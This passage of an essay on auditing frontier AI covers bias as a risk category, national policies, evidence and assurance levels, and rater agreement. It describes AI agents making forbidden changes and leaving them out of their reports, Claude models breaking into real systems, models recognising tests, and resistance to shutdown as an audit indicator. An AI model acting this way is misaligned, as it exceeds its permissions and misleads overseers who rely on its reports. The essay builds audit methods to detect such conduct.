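Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five follow the same model and it gives each of them the same answer, the chance is one in ten. Among a million qualified applicants, all five banks would refuse about 10 people in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an auditor who looked at one bank at a time could not tell the cases apart. Real banks would fall somewhere in between, because they add their own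 data and rules.

Supporters also point to the speed of the harm and the services it affects. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that harms from AI may happen "at a huge scale and very quickly". The committee heard evidence of AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. In the Delphi study, experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to discrimination.

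The remaining argument is that harm adds up even when no single event is serious. One Delphi expert expected unintentional bias in recruitment, insurance and loans to cause losses of more than $2 billion a year, and thought pragmatic measures would struggle to keep losses from discrimination below $20 billion a year. At $20 billion a year, losses would reach the study's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe in five years, but a single year's losses would fall into the gap between the study's two highest levels. The expert gave no calculation, so these figures are more useful for showing how the choice of period changes the result than as an estimate.

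### The case against

Designers who want to keep the list short can reply that bias should be left out because it differs from the other categories in how it arises and how auditors test for it. Testing for biological misuse requires experts who can judge a laboratory plan, whereas testing for bias requires statisticians and thousands of comparable cases. Bias tests can also require data on people's ethnicity or religion, which some countries restrict. France, for example, tightly limits the collection of ethnic statistics. Under the Eticas rule, however, the need for different tests is a reason to give bias its own category.

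The concern about dilution is more serious. If auditors filed 200 findings in a year and 150 concerned minor stereotypes in chatbots, an official could easily overlook the one about a pathogen. Setting a minimum severity, like the one for loss of control, would remove most of this problem.

Another objection is that the best-known cases do not come from frontier models. Facebook's advertising system is a specialized tool, so an audit of frontier models would not have examined it. Hacker and colleagues criticize the EU AI Act as too narrow because it links systemic risk to the most advanced models, even though discrimination can arise in models of many kinds. A bias category in a taxonomy for auditing frontier models would likewise miss much of the problem, though it would miss less as more lenders and employers build their tools on those models.

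Responsibility is also disputed. One Delphi expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that a manufacturer held responsible for every crime committed with its knives would make only blunt ones. On that view, the model is the wrong thing to audit. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took nearly the opposite position, finding that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organizations that use their systems, and that these organizations are often less able to identify risks.

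Finally, many countries already have laws against discrimination, and the Facebook rulings show that these laws can apply to algorithms. But those rulings came only after a campaign group investigated, and the committee called the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused". Existing law is a good reason not to make auditors decide what is illegal, but it is a weaker reason to leave the gap out of an audit, since regulators need evidence to enforce the law.

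### What the Delphi experts thought

On average, the Delphi experts estimated a 5% to 10% chance that discrimination would have a catastrophic outcome within five years, assuming pragmatic measures were in place. Their average estimates for 18 of the other 23 risks, including unequal performance across groups, fell in the same range, so this estimate gives designers little reason either to include bias or to leave it out.

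The experts also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. One expert who researches AI fairness gave a 70% probability to substantial harm, 30% to severe harm and none to catastrophic harm if nothing changed. Another wrote that discriminatory AI was already causing deaths among minority groups, and cited the treatment of Uyghurs in China and of Palestinians. That expert was describing governments that choose to discriminate, and acknowledged that some people would classify this separately.

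The experts' scale for "differential treatment" probably made agreement harder:

| Level | Differential treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, up to noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination |
| 4 Severe | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Systemic oppression at global scale |

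None of these levels has a numerical threshold, and "systemic discrimination" counts as minor. One auditor could reasonably place a biased hiring model used across a whole country at level 2, and another could place it at level 3.

The severity scale proposed earlier has no column for rights violations, but designers could add one that counts the people affected. If they valued each wrongful refusal of an essential service at $10,000, the financial thresholds would convert as follows. Both the value and the column are made up for illustration.

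| Level | Extra people wrongly refused an essential service in 12 months |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 2,000 |
| 2 | Over 2,000, up to 10,000 |
| 3 | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| 4 | Over 100,000, up to 10 million |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 10 million |

If the million extra refusals in the earlier example each affected a different person and concerned an essential service such as housing, they would be level 4. Refusals of a store's loyalty card would not count. Comparing a violation of rights with the other harms on the scale requires a price or some other conversion, though some people will object to putting any price on such a violation.

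### Where countries stand

The EU's rules for frontier models give bias less weight than it first proposed. The first draft of its Code of Practice, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. The final Code does require companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four risks they must always assess. Other EU laws give bias more weight. Hacker and colleagues explain that the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce four kinds of systemic risk, including negative effects on fundamental rights.

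The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* lists a May 2026 agreement that postponed these rules to 2027. The same timeline includes guidelines on algorithmic discrimination published in February 2026 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU.

The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That decision applies to only one institute, so the UK might still accept a bias category that a different regulator handled.

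US federal policy has changed the most. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others. In July 2025 his administration recommended in its AI Action Plan that references to diversity, equity and inclusion be removed from a federal AI risk framework. That month Trump also ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The federal government's concern about bias is therefore mainly about political bias in what models write. If a shared taxonomy used "bias" without defining it, an American federal auditor and a European one could file quite different findings under it.

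Many US states disagree with the federal government. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states maintain that disparate impact law remains in force and that the president cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress. Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that advocates fear new federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI. So a finding that a model treats groups unequally without anyone intending it could matter legally in California but be of little interest to a federal agency.

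China regulates discrimination partly as a matter of content. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination when they choose training data, design algorithms and offer services. The grounds include ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The national standard for generative AI services lists discriminatory content as one of its main risk categories. A test for such content examines answers one at a time, so it could miss a lending model that never writes anything offensive but rejects applicants from one group more often.

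India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 discuss bias and discrimination as risks and call for risk assessment that reflects Indian conditions. The Indian constitution bans discrimination by caste, which a test built around American racial categories would not measure. Language is a concern in many countries. One Delphi expert expected communities whose languages have little training data to suffer disproportionately severe effects even if companies audit their models for fairness.

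### Singapore's exercise

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for such local bias in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. In this red-teaming exercise, participants tried to make four language models produce cultural stereotypes. The 54 in-person participants came from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Indonesia and Japan, and worked in English and their own languages. More than 300 others took part online.

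About 69% of the successful attempts used regional languages and about 31% used English. Gender was the most common subject, at about 26%. These are shares of the successes, so they don't measure how often the models failed in a given language or on a given subject. If participants had made 69% of all their attempts in regional languages, the models would have been equally biased in English. The models are also long out of date.

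The exercise is more useful as a precedent for shared testing. People from nine countries looked for the same kind of fault, and participants from each country could decide which stereotypes mattered there. This suggests countries can share a definition and a method while each keeps its own list of groups. But the exercise tested single answers, so it does not show that countries could agree on a fairness measure for decisions.

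### Three designs

Designers could make bias a core category, leave it to national annexes, or record who is harmed as a facet of every finding.

| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Core category | Every country reports bias, so the totals are comparable | Governments that reject the category may reject the whole taxonomy |
| National annex | Each country can use its own groups, laws and languages | Countries without an annex report nothing, and annexes may not match |
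| Facet | Auditors notice unequal harm in every category, including cyberattacks and loss of control | A model whose only fault is bias has no main heading |

Each part of these designs has a precedent. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make "Bias and Fairness" one of their ten main categories and use annexes, though for sectors rather than countries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative already records the people affected by each incident.

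The best compromise is probably to require the facet everywhere and offer a common annex entry to countries that want it. The facet only records a fact about each finding, so even a government that opposes a bias category might accept it. The common entry would keep countries from writing incompatible definitions. But a severe case of bias could go unrecorded in a country that declines the annex. A core category with a severity limit would be better if enough governments would accept it.

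### A model entry for each design

All three entries are constructed examples. The first could serve as a core category or as the common text for annexes.

| Field | Core category |
|---|---|
| Name | BIAS-1, systemic bias |
| Definition | In decisions about an essential service, the model tends to refuse or harm qualified members of one group more often than equally qualified members of another. |
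| Essential services | Health care, housing, credit, work, education, public benefits, policing and justice |
| Main measure | The share of qualified people wrongly refused, with all four counts for each group |
| Threshold | A gap of at least 2 percentage points that is statistically significant |
| Sample | Enough cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap |
| Severity | Extra people wrongly refused in 12 months of the announced use, and any deaths or losses that follow. Only levels 4 and 5 count in statistics on catastrophic risk. |
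| Result | Bias shown, not ruled out, or ruled out |
| Recorded separately | Whether anyone intended the bias; how many institutions use the same model; the gap in whatever the model replaces |
| Excluded | Offensive answers that affect no decision; political slant; whether the gap is illegal |

Auditors can report "ruled out" only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below 2 points. If a statistically non-significant gap were enough, a developer could pass by testing too few cases.

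The annex entry is for a hypothetical Country C, where caste and language matter more than the groups that foreign tests usually cover.

| Field | National annex |
|---|---|
| Name | C-BIAS-1, based on BIAS-1 |
| Groups | Caste, religion, sex, region and first language |
| Test languages | English and the country's five most widely spoken languages |
| Added to the common text | Stereotypes in single answers, recorded under a separate code, C-BIAS-2 |
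| Changed from the common text | The threshold is 1 percentage point for health care |
| Legal field | The national law that may apply, for the regulator to decide |
| Reporting | National statistics, with the four counts available to other countries |

Because the annex lists its changes, an auditor abroad can ignore the lower threshold and the separate code and still compare the rest.

| Field | Facet |
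|---|---|
| Name | Who is harmed |
| Applies to | Every finding, whatever its main heading |
| Values | All groups about equally; some groups more than others; unknown; not tested |
| Detail | The worst-affected group, its rate of harm, and the rate for everyone else |
| Rule | Do not replace the worst rate with an average. |
| Effect on the main heading | None |

The rule against averages is adapted from Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who measure personal data leaks separately for each type of data so that a low average cannot hide the worst result.

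Suppose an AI agent schedules power cuts in a city with ten districts. It is told to share the cuts equally, but it leaves one mostly minority district without power for 30 hours and the other nine for 3 hours each. The main code is loss of control, and the facet records the 30 hours and the group affected. The citywide average of 5.7 hours would have hidden both. If nobody had told the agent to share the cuts equally, it might not have broken any instruction. Auditors would then have no loss-of-control finding to attach the facet to, and only a country that had adopted the bias entry and counted electricity as an essential service would record the case.

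## Turning each category into audit questions and findings

An auditor can use the entries for BIO-1, LOC-1 and BIAS-1 to name a finding. To produce one, the auditor also needs a question they can answer with evidence, and a record detailed enough for someone in another country to judge the answer.

### From a category to a finding

The payroll fault from the first section shows the steps.

| Step | What the auditor writes | Example |
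|---|---|---|
| Category | The code from the taxonomy | LOC-1, loss of control |
| Audit question | A question about a named system under stated conditions | When the model reconciles invoices, does it change records that its instructions forbid it to touch? |
| Indicator | An observable fact that answers the question | A forbidden change in the server's log |
| Test or document | The source of the evidence | 100 runs on a simulated company network |
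| Result | What happened, with the uncertainty | 6 runs out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% |
| Severity | The level for the worst plausible harm in the announced use | 1 |
| Confidence | How sure the auditor is, and of what | High that the fault exists, medium that it would be as common on a real network |

No single observation could settle "Is the model safe?", so it would not work as an audit question. The indicator, meaning what the auditor counts as evidence, needs the most care. If the question is whether a model resists shutdown, one auditor might count only runs in which it keeps working after the command, while another also counts runs in which it generates arguments against shutting down. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend setting the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results,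 as scientists do when they register a trial. Otherwise an auditor could choose whichever indicator gave the expected answer.

Most categories need more than one question. For BIO-1, an auditor should ask what the model can do with its safeguards off, how often the safeguards fail, and whether staff would notice a failure. If a developer has a very capable model behind strong safeguards, a single result would not show how much depends on them.

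### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) | Comparing models cheaply | Cannot separate models that solve nearly all of it |
| Expert red-teaming | Proving that a failure is possible | Does not measure how common the failure is |
| Human trial | Measuring what people achieve with the model | Slow, expensive and often too small |
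| Internal records | Checking whether a company followed its own rules | The company wrote them and may choose which to share |
| Interviews | Learning how staff make decisions in practice | Depends on memory and candor |
| Incident logs | Finding out what happened in real use | People find only what they search for |

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* illustrates a weakness of benchmarks. According to METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, the models covered in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had reached the top of most tests of autonomy, so the conclusion about their capabilities relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Sixteen employees of the developer are a small and hardly neutral sample, although people who use a model every day may notice things that no benchmark measures.

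An incident log can miss cases even when the company compiling it searches in good faith. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth case there while assembling material for METR. An auditor who had read the log in July would have reported three incidents and had no reason to doubt the number. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no other case as serious.

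Human trials, by contrast, measure the right thing but seldom precisely, as the uplift trials showed. Combining two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses is therefore better than collecting more of one kind.

### Access and levels of assurance

How much an auditor can find out depends largely on access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

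| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, interviews across departments | Problems in systems nobody sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
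| AAL-3, high | Years | The inner workings of all models, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The companies that must hire auditors by the end of December under the White House accord could therefore have an AAL-1 result within weeks, but would have to wait months for AAL-2. A treaty between rivals might need AAL-4, because each side would assume the other was trying to cheat.

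An audit can be right about a model but wrong about the company that developed it. A developer usually has many versions of a model, and an internal one may have wider permissions than the one it sells. The system can also change after the test, for example when the developer connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors" and want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions.

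This is a sensible ambition, though several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing. The contributors also describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the levels do not fit every real case. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That access went beyond a single released system, but the assessment covered only four weeks.

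Audits at the same assurance level still need a shared taxonomy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditors, so two AAL-2 audits could be equally thorough and still define loss of control differently. Their four areas of risk (misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and emergent social phenomena such as addiction to AI) also have no obvious place for systemic bias.

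### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

An auditor can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find that the developer has not shown it to be true. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October, is an example. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

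An auditor's reason for agreeing with a developer matters as much as the agreement. If the risk is low only because a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. A record that said "METR agrees: risk low" would leave this out. A shared format should therefore have separate entries for the auditor's own view of the risk, whether the developer's evidence supports its claim, and the main reason.

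The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers need to know about a veto right because they would never see a review that a company blocked.

Anthropic organized its argument on misalignment as eight numbered claims, and an auditor could turn each into a question. Some would be hard to test. For example, almost any outcome would be consistent with the claim that harm from a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardized claims that outsiders could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine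 human control. A taxonomy can help with the first problem by giving developers common claims to make, but it cannot supply the missing methods, so for now auditors will have to mark many LOC-1 records "low confidence".

METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much deeper access and concerned the risk that AI could automate research and development. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor and a developer can therefore agree on the level of risk but disagree on whether a model has crossed a threshold that triggers a duty.

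Deeper access made METR's assessment harder for others to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other auditors should include a similar table, since it at least shows readers where they are relying on trust.

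### Why the same label does not make results comparable

Two auditors can test the same model against the same category and still get different results. The best evidence comes from three joint tests by government institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reported the first. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

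| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | English, plus one test in 14 languages | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions |
| Second, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Requests involving privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, and attempts to get around safeguards |
| Third, mid-2025 | Two unnamed models as office agents, two others as hackers | 9 for the office agents | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 cybersecurity tasks |

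The models are long out of date, and the institutes mainly wanted to compare methods. None of the exercises tested biological misuse.

**Scoring.** In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model on the same mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. After sharing their code, the institutes traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how long an answer could be, and Singapore's result rose to 96.2%. The British result was 94.8%, so even after the correction, it would have fallen below a 95% threshold while the other two exceeded it.

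Scoring an agent is harder, because the scorer has to judge a whole series of actions. In the third exercise, one AI judge disagreed with human scorers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another disagreed in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some AI judges passed it.

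The model scored 73.3 on the reading test when the British institute gave it basic instructions, and 82.7 when the American institute put more work into the instructions and asked it to reason step by step. In a test of a dangerous capability, a gap like this could determine whether a model crossed a threshold. In the third exercise's cybersecurity tests, however, changing the instructions made no significant difference. Because the effect varies, an auditor cannot apply a standard correction and has to record the wording.

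**Tools and computing power.** Removing one of the hacking agents' tools also had little effect, and so did doubling their limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hide the abilities of stronger models. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, affected only one of the two models.

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change an audit's findings. On one set of 79 tasks, the two models solved 57% and 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. An auditor who reports the average success rate will write 20%. An auditor who counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of recording a success. For a cyberattack that an attacker can retry freely, 89%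 is closer to the real risk.

In the second exercise, safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English. In the third, the office agents behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks with one model and 14% to 35% with the other. The rates varied by language, but with no consistent pattern. Part of the variation came from the translations. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use, the agent failed for a reason unrelated to safety.

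### What to record with each finding

To make a result comparable, or at least to show that it is not, an auditor needs to record the following.

| Part of the record | What to include |
|---|---|
| System | Model and version; safeguards on or off; tools and permissions; whether customers get the same version |
| Method | Question and indicator; prompts, or where an approved laboratory keeps them; language and translator; temperature, token limit and number of attempts; date |
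| Scoring | Who or what scored the answers; the rule for partial failures; how often scorers disagreed; excluded cases |
| Result | Counts as well as percentages; confidence interval; severity; confidence and the reason for it |
| Conditions of the audit | Assurance level; who paid; any right to veto or redact; access the company refused; what nobody tested |
| Expiry | The changes that would make the result out of date |

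The last two rows are the easiest to forget. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds, such as that the agent cannot send email.

### One audit across three categories

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to sell a general-purpose model, Model K, to laboratories, companies and landlords. It claims that the model gives novices no substantial help with biological weapons, stays within its permissions and treats rental applicants equally. A small audit team has ten weeks, can query the model with its safeguards on or off, and can read some internal documents, so this is an AAL-1 audit.

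For biological misuse, the team randomly divides 300 people with basic training into three groups and gives them a harmless substitute planning task. For loss of control, it runs the model as an office agent on a simulated network. For bias, it submits 8,000 invented rental applications, half from each of two groups, after deciding which applicants are qualified.

| Field | BIO-1 | LOC-1 | BIAS-1 |
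|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | Does Model K substantially raise a novice's chance of completing a critical stage? | Does Model K take actions that its operator has forbidden? | Does Model K wrongly refuse qualified people from one group more often? |
| Indicator | Experts rate the plan as workable without knowing who had which tools | A forbidden change in the network log | Refusal of a qualified applicant |
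| Result | Workable plans: 12 of 100 people with 2021 tools, 17 of 100 with the best public model, 19 of 100 with Model K | Forbidden changes in 12 of 400 runs; in 3 of them, the agent left the change out of its report | Wrongly refused: 150 of 3,000 in group A, 240 of 3,000 in group B |
| 95% confidence interval | Uplift over 2021 tools: −3 to 17 percentage points | 2% to 5% of runs | Gap: 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points |
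| Finding | Uplift not ruled out | Fault shown | Bias shown |
| Type of record | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard |
| Severity | 5, based on an expert's written estimate of the later steps | 2, based on a customer's estimate that a corrupted payment run could cost $60 million | 3, for 60,000 extra refusals among 2 million qualified applicants from group B a year |
| Who is harmed | Unknown | Not tested | Group B more than group A |
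| Confidence | Medium in the result, low that it predicts laboratory work | High that the fault exists, medium in the rate | High for invented applicants, medium for real ones |
| Developer's claim | Not supported, but not shown to be false | False | False |
| Recorded separately | Safeguards failed in 3 of 200 attempts by experts | Persistence 1; staff check logs once a day | Unqualified applicants approved: 100 of 1,000 in group A, 90 of 1,000 in group B |
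| Not tested | Experts and new agents | Versions that only the developer's staff use | The gap among the human agents whom the model would replace |

The developer objects to the BIO-1 finding because the seven-point difference from 2021 tools is not statistically significant. That is true, but the confidence interval includes the ten-point threshold in the BIO-1 entry, so the auditor cannot write "ruled out". If a larger trial found the same difference, it would need about 1,100 people in each group to rule out a ten-point difference. The developer's better argument is that Model K did only two points better than the middle group, which used a model that is already available, although a difference measured with so few people is also uncertain.

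Only the BIO-1 record would count in statistics on catastrophic risk, because the other two are below level 4, but the developer still has to fix the problems they describe. The three runs in which the agent left something out of its report deserve particular attention. The omissions might be concealment or just careless summaries, and an AAL-1 audit is unlikely to show which.

The team also opens a record for ESC-1, military escalation, and marks it "not tested" because the team had no trained people to compare with the model.

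### Common failures

The most tempting mistake is to test what is easy to measure. One way to avoid it is to write the audit questions before choosing tests, and to mark a question "not tested" if no good test exists. A team could run 50 public benchmarks on Model K in the time it takes to recruit people for one trial, and the report would look more thorough. But if every recent model scored above 95% on those benchmarks, the team would learn almost nothing about how Model K differs from the others.

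Another mistake is to treat a test in which nothing went wrong as proof of safety. If an agent breaks no rule in 100 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if customers ran the agent a million times a day, there would be about 30,000 violations daily. The auditor should report this upper limit along with the zero violations observed.

A model may also behave safely because it is incompetent. In the third joint exercise, one model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. Canadian researchers found that this reflected weaker ability rather than caution. In Farsi, the model was worse at following malicious instructions and at using the tools it needed to carry them out, so they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. Auditors can check for this by giving the model harmless tasks of the same difficulty.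 If it fails those too, its failure to do harm is not evidence of good behavior.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. In the same exercise, one agent invented a false identity as asked, then warned that such simulations call for responsible use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) questioned whether an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognized the test and partly because the assessment had missed some minor misbehavior. Anthropic's August report also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. More realistic tests help, but an auditor who sees signs of recognition should lower the confidence rating even if the model passed every run.

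## Testing whether different auditors classify the same case alike

In the Model K example, the auditors filed the agent's forbidden changes under LOC-1 with severity 2. Another team reading the same logs might have chosen severity 1, or a cybersecurity code. To find out how often this would happen, designers can run a reliability trial, in which teams in several countries classify the same case files separately and the designers compare the answers. Since every team has the same evidence, a disagreement must come from the taxonomy, the case files or the people using them, not from differences in testing.

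### Designing the trial

A trial might use 100 case files of about a page each, describing what the system did, what its instructions allowed and who was harmed. Some cases should fit no category, because otherwise a team that put every case in a category would look reliable. Designers can also repeat a few cases with the names changed. If a team puts two versions of the same case in different categories, the cause is probably a vague definition or carelessness rather than a difference between countries.

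For each case, every team records the main code, the type of record, the severity and a one-sentence reason. The designers need the reasons to understand why teams disagreed. The teams should not discuss the cases until all of them have submitted their answers. If the files are in several languages, a second translator should check the translations, since a translation error would look like a disagreement about the taxonomy.

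### Cohen's kappa

The share of cases on which two teams agree is a misleading measure, because they would agree on some cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each team answered yes or no at random, at its own usual rate. Suppose two teams each classify the same 100 cases as loss of control or not.

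| | Team B: yes | Team B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Team A: no | 10 | 60 |

The two teams agree on 80 of the 100 cases. Each team says yes 30% of the time, so by chance both would say yes to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and no to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for a total chance agreement of 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The teams achieve roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance. With only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71.

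The correction matters most for rare categories, which in this taxonomy are often the worst ones. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, both teams said yes to 1, both said no to 95, and each team alone said yes to 2. They would agree on 96% of cases, but kappa would be only 0.31. They would agree on only one of the five cases that either team flagged. Designers should therefore include plenty of cases from each category, even if real auditors would rarely see them. Kappa also changes with the mix of cases, so figures from different trials are only roughly comparable.

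For severity levels, a weighted version of kappa treats a disagreement between levels 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. Designers should also check how often teams agree that a case is at level 4 or above, because that threshold determines whether the case counts in the statistics on catastrophic risk. With more than two teams, they can use Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on the same scale.

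### Published agreement figures

Most published figures on agreement come from researchers who classified AI incidents, not from auditors. The largest recent study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,331 incidents involving children. Two researchers separately coded the harm and the cause, and the team measured their agreement on a random sample of 150. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), three or four people instead judged whether incidents matched a precisely worded question, such as whether a self-driving car had caused injury or damage.

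Two other studies classified failures more than harms. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted breakdowns of AI services by technical cause. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) compared the author's classifications of 20 incidents with those of an engineer from Meta, who used only the written definitions. *Farsight* (2024), by contrast, asked raters how far they agreed with the statement "this harm is severe", which contains no thresholds.

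| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Class of failure, 20 incidents | κ = 1.00 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Technical cause, 31 incidents | κ = 0.89 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Kind of harm | α = 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Cause of failure | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | κ = 0.58 |
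| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with a question on chatbots and self-harm | κ = 0.68 on average |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with a question on self-driving cars | κ = 0.56 on average |
| *Farsight* | Likelihood of a harm | κ = 0.14 on average |
| *Farsight* | Severity of a harm | κ = 0.09 on average |

Jiao and colleagues explain that, by Krippendorff's usual standard, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. None of the figures for harm reaches 0.80. People seem to agree fairly well on why a machine broke down, less well on what kind of harm followed, and hardly at all on how severe it was when they had no scale to use. The perfect score deserves some caution, because two people who agree on 86% of cases overall would agree on all 20 cases in a sample about one time in 20.

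In the study by Jiao and colleagues, agreement was lowest where the boundaries between categories are blurred, for example between improper and malicious use. This gives some support for keeping the user's intent out of the main heading. Their codebook also shows how a rule can settle a hard case. An AI system at an American school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a loss of rights rather than physical harm because nobody was injured.

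Mengesha and colleagues also had a language model answer the same questions. The model agreed with the human raters slightly more than the raters agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.56 for cars, 0.81 against 0.68 for chatbots). The researchers tested only one model, once, with few raters, and suspect that one person may have seen the model's labels, so they don't treat this as proof that a model could replace a rater. A model could still be a cheap way to find confusing definitions before a full trial.

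All these figures may well overstate how much countries would agree, since people on one research team share training and often an office. Designers have to look outside AI for evidence about governments.

### A precedent from public health

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement in force since 2007, require countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that may become international emergencies. Annex 2 contains the test. Smallpox, wild polio, SARS and a new subtype of human influenza always count. For anything else, officials answer four questions, which CDC's *International Health Regulations* lists:

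- Does the event seriously affect public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did nobody expect it?
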